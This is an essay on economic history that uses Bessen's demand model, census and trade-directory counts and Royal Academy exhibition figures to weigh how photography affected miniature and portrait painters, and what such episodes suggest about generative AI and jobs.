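# Who lost work and which markets grew when photography and desktop publishing arrived, and what this predicts for generative AI

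## How can a new technique replace workers and enlarge a market at the same time?

Photography, which dates from 1839, made pictures much cheaper to produce. Desktop publishing, which dates from the mid-1980s, did the same for printed pages. It let one person, often outside the printing trade, set type and lay out pages on a personal computer. In both cases newcomers took work from skilled people who had made their living from it, and the public ended up with far more pictures or pages than before. Economists, artists and journalists now cite both episodes in arguments about generative AI, meaning models that produce new images, text or layouts from a written or visual request.

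Members of the French Académie des Sciences saw the first daguerreotypes on 7 January 1839, according to the Metropolitan Museum of Art's *Daguerre (1787–1851) and the Invention of Photography*. Louis Daguerre, a Parisian painter and showman, had made them on silver-plated copper sheets, and each was a unique image. His method became public on 19 August. The next large drop in cost came from the carte de visite, a small paper photograph on card that the Parisian photographer André-Adolphe-Eugène Disdéri patented in 1854, according to the Royal Collection Trust's *Carte de visite*. Disdéri's camera took several portraits on one negative, which the studio could print as often as the sitter liked. The format reached England in 1857, according to the National Science and Media Museum's *Introduction to the carte de visite*.

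In the 1880s, compositors (the workers who arrange type into lines and pages) still picked up letters by hand. With Ottmar Mergenthaler's Linotype, an operator typed at a keyboard and the machine cast a whole line of type in metal. According to the International Printing Museum's *1895 Linotype Model 1*, the first one went into the composing room of the *New York Tribune* in July 1886, and the improved model of 1890 set the standard until the late 1960s. Desktop publishing began in 1985 with PageMaker, a layout program for Apple's Macintosh, and Apple's LaserWriter printer. The Computer History Museum's *Desktop Publishing* also credits PostScript, Adobe's language for describing pages, which made the print match the screen. Text-to-image models, which turn a typed description into a picture, reached a wide public in 2022. One of the best known, Stable Diffusion, came out on 22 August of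 that year (Stability AI, *Celebrating one year(ish) of Stable Diffusion*, 2023).

### Products, occupations, workers and trades

Substitution happens when a new technique, or the workers who use it, takes over work that customers or employers used to pay an existing group to do. Market expansion happens when total purchases of a kind of product rise because it has become cheaper, better or newly available. The two can happen together because the same fall in price can cause both.

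People who disagree about whether photography "killed" an art are often talking about different things. Some mean a product, such as the portrait miniature, a small painted likeness, often in watercolour on ivory, that its owner held, wore or sent. Others mean an occupation, such as miniature painter. Others mean an incumbent, someone already practising a trade when the new technique arrives, such as a painter aged forty in 1845. Still others mean the whole trade, which for likenesses includes painters, photographers and everyone else who makes and sells them. An occupation can disappear while its former members do well in other work, and a trade can grow while its incumbents lose their livelihoods.

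*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020) studies how AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, replaced switchboard operators with dial equipment between 1920 and 1940. After a city switched to dial, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working there as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent and stayed down. Young women's employment rate in those cities did not fall, because offices and restaurants hired more of them. The women who already worked as operators fared worse. Ten years later, they were more likely than comparable women to have stopped working, and those still in work were more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

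*Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) followed Swedish workers from 1985 and compared people whose occupations later shrank with similar people whose occupations did not. Workers in shrinking occupations lost 2 to 5 per cent of their earnings over the years to 2013. Those who had started in the lowest-paid third of their occupation lost 8 to 11 per cent. Sweden's heavy spending on retraining may have reduced these losses, although the same economists found similarly modest average losses in American data, where the estimates were noisier.

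### The demand model

James Bessen, an economist at Boston University School of Law, has developed a simple account of when a labour-saving technique adds jobs to an industry and when it removes them. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) explains it using cloth. If L is the number of weavers and A is the amount of cloth each weaver makes in a year, total yearly output is A × L.

Bessen assumes that labour is the only cost and that firms compete hard enough to pass every saving on to buyers. The price of a yard of cloth, p, therefore equals the wage, w, divided by output per weaver:

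p = w / A

Write D(p) for the quantity that buyers want at price p. Firms make what buyers will take, so D(p) = A × L, and dividing both sides by A gives the number of weavers:

L = D(p) / A

A better loom raises A, and this pulls on L in two directions. Each yard needs less labour, which cuts jobs. Each yard also costs less, so buyers want more of it, which adds jobs. The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought for each one per cent fall in the product's own price. Call it e. If e stays constant, demand takes the form D(p) = k × p^(−e), where k stands for the size of the market. Putting w/A in place of p gives

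L = k × w^(−e) × A^(e − 1)

With the wage held fixed, employment is proportional to A raised to the power e − 1, so a better loom increases the number of weavers when e is above 1 and reduces it when e is below 1.

If output per worker rises tenfold, the price drops by 90 per cent whatever the elasticity. The other quantities, as multiples of their starting levels, are as follows.

| Price elasticity (e) | Price | Quantity bought | Workers employed |
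|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 31.6 | 3.16 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, buyers take more than three times as much cloth, but two in three weavers lose their jobs because the extra sales are too small to absorb the labour that the loom saves. So a market can expand while its workers lose, even with no rival product or occupation. Total spending also falls to 32% of its old level, since all revenue goes to wages in this model.

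Market growth offset most of the job losses among bank tellers. Bessen (2015) reports that cash machines helped cut the number of tellers in an average American urban branch from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, and banks increased the number of urban branches by 43 per cent. Multiplying the two changes (0.65 × 1.43) gives about 0.93, so the total number of urban tellers fell by only about 7 per cent.

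Officials had already seen the same thing in English cotton mills. In the report on the 1861 census, reproduced in Vision of Britain's *Occupations of the People*, they observed that machinery usually cut the number of weavers while cloth output rose sharply. In cotton, though, it had increased the number of workers by lowering the price of cotton goods "so much as to place them within the reach of innumerable customers".

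### Why growth can turn into decline

The constant elasticity is a simplifying assumption. Bessen's larger claim is that elasticity falls as a market fills up. The reasoning goes back to the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who pointed out in 1844 that buyers put the same good to uses of very different value. People value a first set of clothes highly, for example, and curtains less. At any given price, they buy cloth only for the uses they value above that price.

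Suppose the possible uses of cloth have values spread evenly between nothing and £10. At £8, only a fifth of the uses are worth paying for. A one per cent price cut, 8p, adds another 0.8 per cent of all possible uses, which raises sales by 4 per cent, so the elasticity is 4. At £5 the elasticity is 1. At £2, people already buy cloth for four fifths of the uses, so a one per cent cut raises sales by only 0.25 per cent, and the elasticity is 0.25. Employment in the model is proportional to price times quantity, so it rises from 1.6 units at £8 to 2.5 at £5, then falls to 1.6 at £2 and 0.9 at £1. Output per worker rises throughout, but jobs eventually fall because few uses for cloth are left to add.

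Bessen shows that the same turn occurs with several common distributions, and fits one of them to two centuries of American data. The estimated elasticity fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. During the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold and consumption a hundredfold, which implies roughly three times as much labour. The market then became saturated, a change that Bessen's column *Automation and jobs* describes as adults going from owning a single set of clothing to having full closets. American makers of broadwoven textiles employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though imports account for some of the later losses.

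The fit is very close, but forecasters should not make too much of it. It covers three manufactured commodities, Bessen calls the elasticities very rough, and he had seen the whole curve before fitting it. A forecaster in 1860 with the same equations would have known that cotton employment would peak, but would have had no good way to tell when. Partly for this reason, Bessen limits the framework's use for AI to ten or twenty years. The other reason is that it covers techniques that make a worker more productive. If a machine does the entire job, demand for the product no longer creates work for people in that job. The framework is still used within those limits. The *Financial Times* discussed it in its coverage of AI and jobs, according to Boston University's *Will AI bring a “jobpocalypse”?* (2026).

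### When somebody else makes the cheaper product

The model doesn't cover the case that matters most for picture-makers, in which a product has a close substitute whose price changes substantially. Bessen states in a footnote that the demand curve holds only if cloth has no close substitute or if the substitute's price hardly moves. Miniature painters in the 1840s had to compete with photographers while painting no faster than before, unlike weavers, who had the power loom.

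Cross-price elasticity is the percentage fall in purchases of one product for each 1 per cent fall in the price of a rival product. If it is constant at 0.3, sales of the old product are proportional to the rival's price raised to the power 0.3. A 90 per cent fall in the rival's price then reduces sales of the old product to 0.1^0.3, or 0.50, of their previous level, although its own price and quality have not changed. Each painter still produces as much per year, so half the painters have no work.

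Together with the bottom row of the table, this gives a second answer to the heading's question. Suppose a town buys 100 miniatures and 100 photographs a year, and photographs become 90 per cent cheaper, with an elasticity of 1.5. The town now buys about 3,160 photographs and 50 miniatures. The same price cut has increased total sales of likenesses sixteenfold and halved the miniature painters' sales.

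The value 0.3 is an illustration, not an estimate for ivory miniatures. A price fall on that scale is realistic, however. Large paper prints from English studios cost £2 to £4 in the 1850s, the National Science and Media Museum notes, and stationers later sold celebrity cartes for a shilling to one shilling and sixpence. A shilling is a fortieth of £2, though the carte was a much smaller picture that the studio sold in bulk. The formula doesn't apply to the invention itself, because nobody could buy a photograph in 1838 and so there is no percentage fall to calculate. It can only describe the later stages, when a rival already on sale gets cheaper.

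Incumbents can also compete by cutting their prices. If the demand for miniatures has an own-price elasticity of 1.5, painters who want their old volume back must charge about 37 per cent less. Because they have no new technique to lower their costs, the discount comes out of their income. A headcount would then show as many miniature painters as before, but not that they had lost over a third of their earnings.

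A new technique can also shift work from one occupation to another within the same industry. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, gives the example of typesetting, where designers who laid out pages on a computer no longer had to send them out to compositors for every revision. A summary for RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, describes this as "humans using machines to replace other humans". Compositors had themselves taken over the Linotype, but designers took over desktop publishing. In Bessen's model, the occupation without the new tool loses jobs if employers swap one kind of worker for another more readily than customers respond to the lower price, and gains jobs if customers are more responsive.

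Bessen tested the idea on 317 American occupations between 1980 and 2013. Average computer use in an occupation was associated with employment growth about 1.7 per cent a year faster than no computer use. But occupations grew more slowly when other occupations in the same industry used computers more, and the combined gain was only about 0.45 per cent a year. These are associations, and employers may have bought computers first for the occupations they already meant to expand. Even so, most of the gain in occupations that used computers came at the expense of others.

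### What the historical records can and cannot show

Nobody recorded elasticities for most nineteenth-century trades, and consistent price series are rare. Historians instead use censuses, trade directories and exhibition catalogues, each of which measures something slightly different from the number of people who lost work.

A census is the closest thing to a count of an occupation, but the 1861 census report, as transcribed by Vision of Britain, acknowledges several faults. Householders used several thousand names for their occupations. One name could cover different jobs, and one job could have different names in different counties. People with two trades were told to list them in order of importance, and the clerks generally took only the first. A miniature painter who had begun to take photographs on the side would thus appear as a painter, and a year or two later, once photography had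 become the main work, as a photographer, though the change was gradual. The clerks also kept retired people under their old profession, so the census overstates how many people still worked in a declining trade. Officials had also entirely revised the classification since 1851.

The census counted 45 photographers in England and Wales in 1851 and 2,534 in 1861, an increase too large to come from reclassifying occupations. The number of engravers fell from 4,948 to 4,715 over the same period. Census officials blamed photography, but a revised list of occupations might easily cause a 5 per cent drop by itself. Their report also counts all artistic painters together, 4,637 men and 853 women, without separating those who painted miniatures from those who painted in oils.

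Trade directories, the printed lists customers used to find a shop or studio, came out far more often than the census, so they show quick changes better. But they list businesses rather than workers, so a studio with a dozen assistants gets one entry, the same as a man working alone. A business that advertised under two headings may be counted twice. A fall in the number of entries may mean that the trade is shrinking or that a few large firms are taking over the small ones.

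Exhibition catalogues are better still for art, since they name the artist, the work and the year. But they include only the works a committee accepted for limited wall space, and many working portraitists never submitted anything. If fewer miniatures were exhibited, fewer people may have painted them, or the committee may have come to prefer other work.

None of these records lets us compare the same trade in the same years with and without the invention, which is what we would need to settle the matter. Feigenbaum and Gross could approximate that comparison because AT&T switched to dial one city at a time. Of their nearly 3,000 cities, 332 had switched by 1940, and they could check that young women's employment had moved in parallel in cities with and without dial before the change. A national count of miniature painters provides no comparison group of cities without photography. The nearest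 available check is the trend before 1839. If the number of miniature painters was already falling in the 1830s, Daguerre did not start the fall. If it kept rising through the 1840s, it might still have risen faster without him.

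## What happened to miniature painters after 1839?

People used miniatures much as they later used photographs, which left miniature painters more exposed to the camera than other artists. Court artists in England and France painted the first miniatures in the 1520s, according to the V&A museum in London. Owners wore them in lockets or carried them in their pockets, and Hans Holbein painted one of Anne of Cleves so that Henry VIII could judge the face of a woman he planned to marry. People also gave them as tokens of friendship, loyalty and love, according to Lester in *The Renaissance of Miniature Painting*. A critic in *Modern Miniatures* (1918) wrote that the miniature "served the same purpose as the photograph".

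### What a miniature cost

A head-and-shoulders miniature typically took 30 hours and at least half a million brushstrokes, according to The Johnston Collection's *Miniature Portraits*. A collector's essay, *miniatures and photograph* (2007), estimates that few painters finished more than 100 a year. The two figures are consistent, since 100 miniatures at 30 hours each would take 60 hours a week for 50 weeks.

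Samuel Finney, a disillusioned attorney, taught himself to paint on ivory in the 1740s and was soon good enough to charge three guineas a head, according to his memoirs, which the V&A quotes. That price was at the lower end of the trade. A guinea was 21 shillings, so a painter who sold 100 miniatures a year at that price would take in £315 before paying for ivory and rent.

Henry Pollock, a daguerreotypist in Baltimore, said he made 5,500 likenesses a year, according to the same collector's essay. He may have exaggerated. If the figure is right, he made about 18 every working day, so unless he ran several cameras, no sitter can have taken much more than half an hour. He could have matched the miniature painter's £315 by charging the equivalent of 1s 2d a likeness, though plates and assistants would have raised the price he needed. He could also have left one miniature painter with no work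 by taking 100 customers, fewer than one in fifty of his own sitters. Most of his other sitters had probably never been in the market for a miniature.

Not all early photographs were cheap. In the 1850s, studios charged £2 to £4 for a large print, about what Finney had asked for a miniature. Disdéri's cartes cost 20 francs a dozen, according to Gernsheim (1962) in *Creative Photography*. That was 16 shillings, or 1s 4d each. Finney's miniatures cost nearly fifty times as much per likeness, but the comparison is rough because he set his price a century earlier, as a beginner. Customers also had to buy a whole dozen cartes, so they spent about a quarter of Finney's price.

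### The case that photography destroyed the trade

Painters and curators of the time blamed photography. Around 1845 the miniaturist Alfred Tidey showed his *Boy with White Mice* to the poet and collector Samuel Rogers, who told him to go on working in the same style. Tidey did not dare reply that nobody had offered to buy it. He recalled that photography was then "threatening to annihilate Miniature Painting as an art". The story comes from *The English Miniature* (Quennell, 1982), a review of the book of the same name by John Murdoch, Jim Murrell, Patrick Noon and Roy Strong. In 1865 the South Kensington Museum, now the V&A, showed over 3,000 miniatures, and its director wrote that the art had "suddenly collapsed before the cheap mechanical processes of photography".

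Photographs kept getting cheaper, while miniature painters worked no faster. The painters' main advantage was colour, which photographers soon added by hand. The V&A owns a tinted photograph of a girl, Mary Sophia Nevison, from about 1855–60. Even the royal family acquired painted photographs. The Royal Collection Trust's *Princess Beatrice (1857-1944) later Princess Henry of Battenburg* describes a miniature from the 1860s, barely an inch high, painted in watercolour over a photograph by John Mayall.

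Photography also changed what customers wanted from a painted likeness. *Modern Miniature Painting*, written during the later revival, complained that the camera had taught people to expect an obvious realism, so that the miniature had largely stopped being an ornament and become a plain portrait. Painters who offered that realism were competing with photographers at what photographers did best.

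### Did the fall begin before photography?

The best evidence on timing comes from the Royal Academy's annual exhibition, the main showcase for artists in London. The available counts come from more than one kind of source.

| Year | Miniatures shown | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1812 | about 144 | modern count from the catalogue |
| 1830 | more than 300 | general accounts, no method given |
| 1838 | over 200 | scholarly history of the English miniature |
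| 1859 | none | historian of photography |
| 1870 | 33 | general accounts, no method given |

The 1812 count comes from *Gender and the “Present State of … Public Taste”*, an essay in the Royal Academy Chronicle, an online history of the exhibition. The essay also gives 114 in one place, but its percentages fit only 144. Quennell takes the 1838 count, of works by some thirty artists, from Murdoch and his colleagues. The figures for 1830 and 1870 are often repeated in general accounts of photography, but they have the weakest support.

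If all the figures are right, the number of miniatures exhibited fell by about a third between 1830 and 1838, before anyone in Britain could buy a photograph. If the exhibition had kept losing a third of its miniatures every eight years, it would have shown about 40 in 1870, close to the reported 33. A sceptic could therefore explain the whole decline without photography.

But this puts too much weight on two rounded numbers. Different people made the counts, and they may have counted differently. A single frame could hold several likenesses (the enamel painter Henry Bone showed five in one frame in 1811), so one person might have counted five works where another counted one. The Academy also left its old rooms at Somerset House after 1836, which changed the space available. With thirty artists sending about seven works each, a few deaths or retirements could shift the total. The 1838 figure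 is also well above the 1812 one, which doesn't suggest a long decline.

The later counts also conflict. Gernsheim writes that demand fell gradually after daguerreotype portraits arrived in 1841 and reached its lowest point in 1859, when for the first time the Academy showed no miniatures. Lester says only that they were rare by the late 1850s. If there were none in 1859 and 33 in 1870, miniatures must have partly recovered during the 1860s, but Quennell writes that they only began to lose their popular appeal in that decade. At least one of these accounts is wrong about the dates.

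Other signs of an early decline concern prestige more than sales. According to the Royal Academy Chronicle's *Henry Bone's Enamels and the Triumph of Skill*, Academicians had looked down on miniatures since the early 1790s, partly because so many amateurs painted them, and in 1793 they moved miniatures from the Great Room to lesser galleries downstairs. The public still liked them, and painters kept exhibiting hundreds of them. A critic in The Spectator wrote in 1889 that the art had "passed from us" sixty years before, or about 1829. That was a judgement of taste about the gaudy colours of Sir William Ross, who had plenty of work from Queen Victoria long after 1829.

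Changes in fashion may have hurt miniature painters independently of photography. By the nineteenth century, miniatures had grown larger, and people hung them on walls or stood them on pianos instead of wearing them, according to Antiques Trade Gazette's *Miniature materials*. A photograph could replace a miniature on a piano more easily than one worn as jewelry, because the miniature on the piano was less distinct from other small framed portraits.

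### Edinburgh's directories

EdinPhoto's *Edinburgh Trades* counts the businesses listed in the city's Post Office directories every ten years. There were 12 miniature painters in 1840, 9 in 1850, 8 in 1860 and 3 in 1870. From 1880 to 1940, the counts were 4, 2, 4, 6, 4, 1 and 1.

With numbers this small, we can detect a large change but not a gradual one. If nothing had changed between 1840 and 1860, each of the 20 entries in those two years would have been equally likely to fall in either, and a split at least as tilted towards 1840 as 12 to 8 would turn up about a quarter of the time. The drop from 12 to 8 could easily be luck. The drop from 12 to 3 by 1870 is probably real, because a split that uneven would turn up less than one time in fifty if nothing had changed.

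It may still overstate the loss, because some miniature painters may have moved to the heading "artists", where the number of businesses rose from 8 to 33 between 1850 and 1860. The series also starts in 1840, so it cannot show whether the trade was already shrinking in the 1830s.

The timing is suggestive, though. Edinburgh had only two photographers in 1850, and it had lost three miniature painters since 1840. It lost five more between 1860 and 1870, the most in any decade of the series, while the number of photographers rose from 27 to 41 and the carte de visite was most popular. Five closures are weak evidence alone, but they fit Quennell's dating. Most plausibly, the daguerreotype hurt the British trade in the 1840s and cheap paper photographs ended most of it over the next two decades.

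### Rooseboom's doubts and Menick's objection

The best-known sceptic is Hans Rooseboom, a Dutch photography scholar and curator, who argues that photography did painters much less harm than people suppose. He points out that the Dutch miniature trade was declining before photography and that there are "barely any hard figures" on portrait painters or their earnings. John Menick, an artist who has written a series of essays on generative AI and art, admires much of Rooseboom's work but accuses him of "occasional obtuseness" about the miniature.

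Menick never develops the charge into an argument. The essay's most relevant evidence comes from the art historian Aaron Scharf, who named several painters who had switched from miniatures to photography as early as 1841. This is good evidence that some painters saw customers moving to photography, but it doesn't show how many did. Menick also partly supports Rooseboom by pointing out that a monochrome image on a metal plate was a poor match for a coloured painting on ivory, so public taste would have had to change radically for one to replace the other.

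Menick's objection still has some merit, though he doesn't develop it. If the trade was shrinking before 1839, something else was hurting it, but we don't know how many customers it would have kept without photography. The lack of figures makes it as hard to show that photography wasn't to blame as to show that it was. Rooseboom claims only that photography cannot be blamed "entirely", so it could have caused most of the damage. As for taste, tinted photographs narrowed the gap in colour, and the low price of a carte gave customers a strong reason to accept the remaining difference. The Dutch decline is also weak evidence about Britain, where the Academy was still showing over 200 miniatures in 1838.

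### Who was most exposed

The painters who served poorer customers, to whom a few shillings mattered most, seem to have given up miniatures first. According to a V&A gallery caption quoted in *A technological revolution in miniature* (Belam, 2009), many miniaturists "at the cheaper end of the market" took up photography.

Women were also heavily exposed. The Royal Academy Chronicle counts 31 portraits by women in the 1812 exhibition (though it elsewhere counts 30), of which 20, or 65 per cent, were miniatures. Subtracting these from the totals of 384 portraits and 144 miniatures leaves 353 portraits by men, of which 124, or 35 per cent, were miniatures. Men still made six in seven of the miniatures, so most of the painters who stood to lose were men. But miniatures made up a larger share of women's portraits, so women had less other portrait work to fall back on.

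Some of these women had built substantial careers. Charlotte Jones was miniature painter to the Princess of Wales. Emma Kendrick held a similar post with a German princess, published a treatise on miniature painting in 1830 and exhibited until 1840. Others were amateurs who may never have needed the money, and the catalogue does not distinguish them from the professionals. It also predates the daguerreotype by 27 years, so it can show only which kind of artist was vulnerable.

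*Portraiture in Sussex Before Photography* includes a list, compiled by Orams and Simkin, of miniature painters with links to Sussex. Eight of the women listed were active in the 1840s or 1850s, and none has a recorded date of activity after 1859. Nine of the men from the same decades were still active in 1869 or later. The comparison is imperfect because the men often painted other things as well, a woman's name could drop out of the records when she married, and dates of activity depend heavily on who exhibited. The pattern is what one would expect if photography had ended these women's careers, but it does not prove that it did.

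### The customers who stayed

Rich customers kept buying miniatures. Queen Victoria employed Ross continually, and the Royal Collection has more than fifty of his miniatures. In the 1840s she and Prince Albert also gave several important commissions to Robert Thorburn, who painted the largest known miniatures on ivory, according to the curator Vanessa Remington. The Royal Collection Trust's *Victorian Miniatures in the Collection of Her Majesty The Queen* describes the first two decades of the reign as the art's "last great flourish". The collection is bound to make the trade look healthier than it was, because it consists of what the most loyal customer bought.

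These buyers paid for things that a photograph lacked, including durability and, until photographers took up tinting, colour. According to the collector's essay, early photographs faded even more readily than watercolour. The essay adds that painters with wealthy clients could carry on, though even the best of them, such as the American John Henry Brown, changed their style under the camera's influence.

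Two of the Sussex painters kept working for decades after 1839. Daniel Byrne first exhibited in 1836 and was still in business in Brighton as a miniature painter in 1881, when he was in his late sixties. Charles Basebe, whose sitters included Prince Albert, painted a miniature on ivory as late as 1864. He died in 1880 leaving less than £300, and several of his sons became photographers. A census would have counted both men as survivors of their trade, but a long career did not guarantee a good living.

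### The revival of the 1890s

The 1865 exhibition in South Kensington was meant to revive miniature painting, but the revival came only thirty years later. In May 1896 a group of artists founded the Society of Miniature Painters, which received a royal charter in 1904. According to Menick, who relies on Scharf, the Royal Academy again showed miniatures by the hundred for about two decades. By then photographs were commonplace, and a painted likeness had become a novelty. H. M. Tindall, writing about the "miniature craze" in an 1899 magazine, admitted that photography had had "no difficulty for a time in sweeping miniatures out of the field", but thought that people now saw the two as different things.

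Photographers helped lead the revival. W. & D. Downey, who photographed the Queen, may have started the fashion by copying photographs onto ivory in watercolour. Arthur Esme Collings, who ran photographic studios in Hove and London, took up miniatures around 1897 and published a brochure on their revival. His New Bond Street studio soon became the headquarters of the new society. One surviving Collings miniature, of the soprano Adelina Patti, is a reproduction stuck to the same card mount he used for photographs. For a studio like his, the miniature was an expensive extra to sell to people who came for a photograph.

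The painters were different people from those of the 1840s. Of the 29 artists on the Sussex list whose recorded activity begins in 1895 or later, 25 were women. Yet Kelly's Directory of Sussex for 1899 listed only one miniature painter, Collings. Most of the others evidently exhibited without advertising a business. Some may have sold their work privately, but few can have made a living from it. The fashion also reached the United States, where the Pennsylvania Academy of the Fine Arts was soon holding its sixth annual miniature exhibition "despite the powerful rivalry of photography" (Laurvik, *Sixth Annual Exhibition of Miniatures*).

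In Edinburgh, the revival brought the number of miniature painters back up to six by 1910, half as many as in 1840. The city had 63 photographers at the time. The society founded in 1896 still holds an annual exhibition of about 700 works. Lester reports that a portrait by one of its leading painters can cost nearly £2,000, while many other works sell for a few hundred.

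## Did photography take work from portrait painters?

Portrait painters in oils had more protection from the camera than miniaturists did. Their pictures were large, in full colour and meant for a wall, and most of their customers had no need to save money by choosing a photograph. But they too sold likenesses for a living, and Daguerre was promising the public detailed views in a few minutes "without any notion of drawing". The promise appears in his notice for an exhibition of about forty daguerreotypes, due to open on 15 January 1839, which Newhall reproduces in *Eighteen Thirty-Nine*.

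### What painters said at the time

In 1839, a Dutch periodical printed a letter warning that photography "could cause some alarm to our Dutch painters". Painters' first responses were often hostile, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Naturalists* (2026). American portrait painters expected photography to put them out of work, according to Fine Books Magazine's *Creative Destruction and the Photography Revolution*. But British artists and critics seem mostly to have welcomed it, both as a tool and as an art, according to Conway Morris's review of a Tate Britain exhibition.

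The most famous reaction to photography, the French history painter Paul Delaroche's declaration on seeing a daguerreotype in 1839 that painting was dead, may never have happened. Farkas's *Mostantól a festészet halott* ("From now on painting is dead") traces the remark to a history of photography that Gaston Tissandier published in 1874, 18 years after Delaroche died. In Tissandier's version, Delaroche snatched a plate from Daguerre's hands and showed it to everybody, crying that painting was dead from that day. The photography historian Helmut Gernsheim revived the story in 1955, attached it to the official presentation of August 1839 and called the remark a hysterical outburst. Stephen Bann, who wrote the modern study of Delaroche, found no primary source for the remark.

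Two documents from 1839 suggest that Delaroche thought nearly the opposite. On 11 January the newspaper *Le National* reported that he praised Daguerre's pictures and thought even the most gifted painter could learn from them about light and shade. In February the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot wrote to William Henry Fox Talbot, the English inventor of the photographic negative, that Delaroche and his fellow painter Horace Vernet believed artists had an endless amount to learn from Daguerre's pictures. Farkas asks why a man who admired daguerreotypes in January would have despaired of them in August, and why nobody wrote the remark down for decades. But Farkas doesn't rule it out, since the idea was already circulating.

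The saying was certainly a cliché by the time Tissandier wrote. Gustave Flaubert mocked something like it in his satirical dictionary of 1870s platitudes, according to Photo Museum Ireland's *From today, painting is dead*. Tissandier may simply have attributed a common saying to a famous painter. Delaroche finished a 27-metre mural for the École des Beaux-Arts in 1842, taught several men who became leading photographers, and kept painting until he died.

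### Artists in the census

The British censuses at least cover everybody, but officials changed both the territory and the heading between 1841 and 1861, the two counts that matter most here. The 1841 figures come from A Vision of Britain's *1841 Census of Great Britain, Occupations*, and the 1861 figures from Ditto Books' *Alphabetical and classified arrangement of the occupations of the males and females*.

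| | 1841: "Artist (Fine Arts)", Great Britain | 1861: "Artist, Painter", England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 4,038 | 4,637 |
| Women | 299 | 853 |
| All | 4,337 | 5,490 |

The number of artists rose by 27 per cent between 1841 and 1861, even though the later count leaves out Scotland. Great Britain had about 18.5 million people in 1841, and England and Wales had about 20 million in 1861, so the number of artists per million people rose from about 234 to 274 while photography became a separate occupation.

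The size of the rise is much less certain than its direction. Women account for nearly half of it, and the 1841 census recorded women's work poorly. Among men alone, the number per million rose only from about 218 to 231. The headings also differ. "Artist (Fine Arts)" could include people who did not paint, in which case the number of painters grew more than the table suggests. But a new heading can also inflate growth. The census counted 167 authors in 1841 and 1,673 people under "Author, Editor, Writer" in 1861, a tenfold rise too large to reflect real growth alone.

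A bigger problem is that neither heading separates portrait painters from other painters. A portraitist who lost his sitters and turned to landscapes, or to colouring photographs, could still call himself an artist. The 1861 census also came only four years after the carte de visite reached England. The figures make a collapse of painting as an occupation before 1861 very unlikely, but they don't rule out heavy losses in portraiture or later losses.

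### Portrait painters in Edinburgh

The Edinburgh directories do list portrait painters separately for a whole century. These are EdinPhoto's counts of businesses, and the total also includes the city's few miniature painters.

| Year | Portrait painters | Landscape painters | Listed simply as artists | All four headings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 26 | 8 | 12 | 58 |
| 1850 | 28 | 7 | 8 | 52 |
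| 1860 | 21 | 8 | 33 | 70 |
| 1870 | 24 | 15 | 44 | 86 |
| 1880 | 31 | 14 | 78 | 127 |
| 1890 | 28 | 10 | 131 | 171 |
| 1900 | 16 | 5 | 128 | 153 |
| 1910 | 13 | 2 | 139 | 160 |
| 1920 | 11 | 0 | 100 | 115 |
| 1930 | 1 | 0 | 81 | 83 |
| 1940 | 3 | 0 | 38 | 42 |

Edinburgh had more portrait painters in 1880 than in 1840, although by then it also had 43 photographers. The only early sign that photography hurt portrait painters is their drop from 28 to 21 in the 1850s, when photographers first set up in the city in numbers. A drop at least that steep would happen by chance about one time in five if nothing had changed. As with the miniature painters, some of the seven may have moved to the "artists" heading.

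Painters listing themselves under a different heading could also explain much of the later fall. Landscape painters disappeared from the directories even faster than portrait painters, which suggests that painters of all kinds were dropping their specialist titles. Between 1880 and 1910, the portrait and landscape headings together lost 30 businesses, while the "artists" heading gained 61.

But relabelling doesn't fit the decade with the largest fall. In the 1890s the number of portrait painters fell from 28 to 16, and the number of artists also fell slightly, from 131 to 128. If all twelve missing portraitists had moved to the general heading, fifteen other artists must have left it. Some of the twelve probably gave up. If photography was the cause, it is unclear why the fall took half a century, and why landscape painters halved in number at the same time. Cheap hand-held cameras, on sale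 from 1888, may explain the fall, since they let people photograph their own families. But they would have hurt professional photographers sooner, and Edinburgh gained five of those in the 1890s.

After 1910 nearly every small trade in the directories shrank. Between 1910 and 1940, the number of clock and watchmakers in the city fell from 131 to 31, and the number of photographers from 63 to 22. The near disappearance of portrait painters in these years is therefore weak evidence of competition from the camera.

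The most likely reason for the long growth before 1900 is that incomes were rising and people were buying more monuments and things for their homes. Between 1840 and 1900, the number of clock and watchmakers in Edinburgh rose from 33 to 132, and the number of sculptors, whose work photographers could not replace, rose from 4 to 38. The number of painters under all four headings rose from 58 to 153, a factor of 2.6, compared with a factor of 4 for clockmakers. Painting might have grown faster without photography, but this comparison is too loose to establish that, because clocks and pictures have different customers and there were only four sculptors at the start.

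Photographers also gave painters work. Edinburgh studios needed retouchers, and several offered portraits "finished in oils, watercolours or crayons", as EdinPhoto notes. An unknown number of the 139 "artists" of 1910 may have earned part of their living this way. The growing number of people listed under that heading is therefore good evidence that more people were selling artistic skill, but much weaker evidence that more customers were ordering paintings.

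### Rooseboom's Dutch painters

Hans Rooseboom has made the fullest argument that photography did painters little harm. PetaPixel's *If AI is Killing Photography, Does That Mean Photography Killed Painting?* (2022) gives his main findings, taken from an article by Livia Gershon in *JSTOR Daily*. He found only one report of an artist displaced by photography in the writings of Dutch painters and their contemporaries. The report, from 1874, describes a portrait painter, recently dead, who had ended up on "the edge of poverty". Its writer blamed his marriage and many children first, and photography second.

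But Rooseboom also found signs of good business. The painter Jan Adam Kruseman said in 1846 that art had woken up after languishing for a long time. He named some forces holding it back, including public taste, critics and fashion, but not photography. In 1910 the portraitist Jan Veth was behind with promised work and hated to cancel any of it. Other artists complained of too little work, but Rooseboom easily found similar complaints from before 1839. Some painters considered portraiture a lesser form and even hoped photographers would take it over, leaving them free to paint more ambitious pictures.

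Painters had slack years before photography, so a painter's complaint about lack of work in 1860 does not show that photography was the cause. Such complaints would be evidence of displacement only if they became more common after photography arrived, and nobody seems to have counted them.

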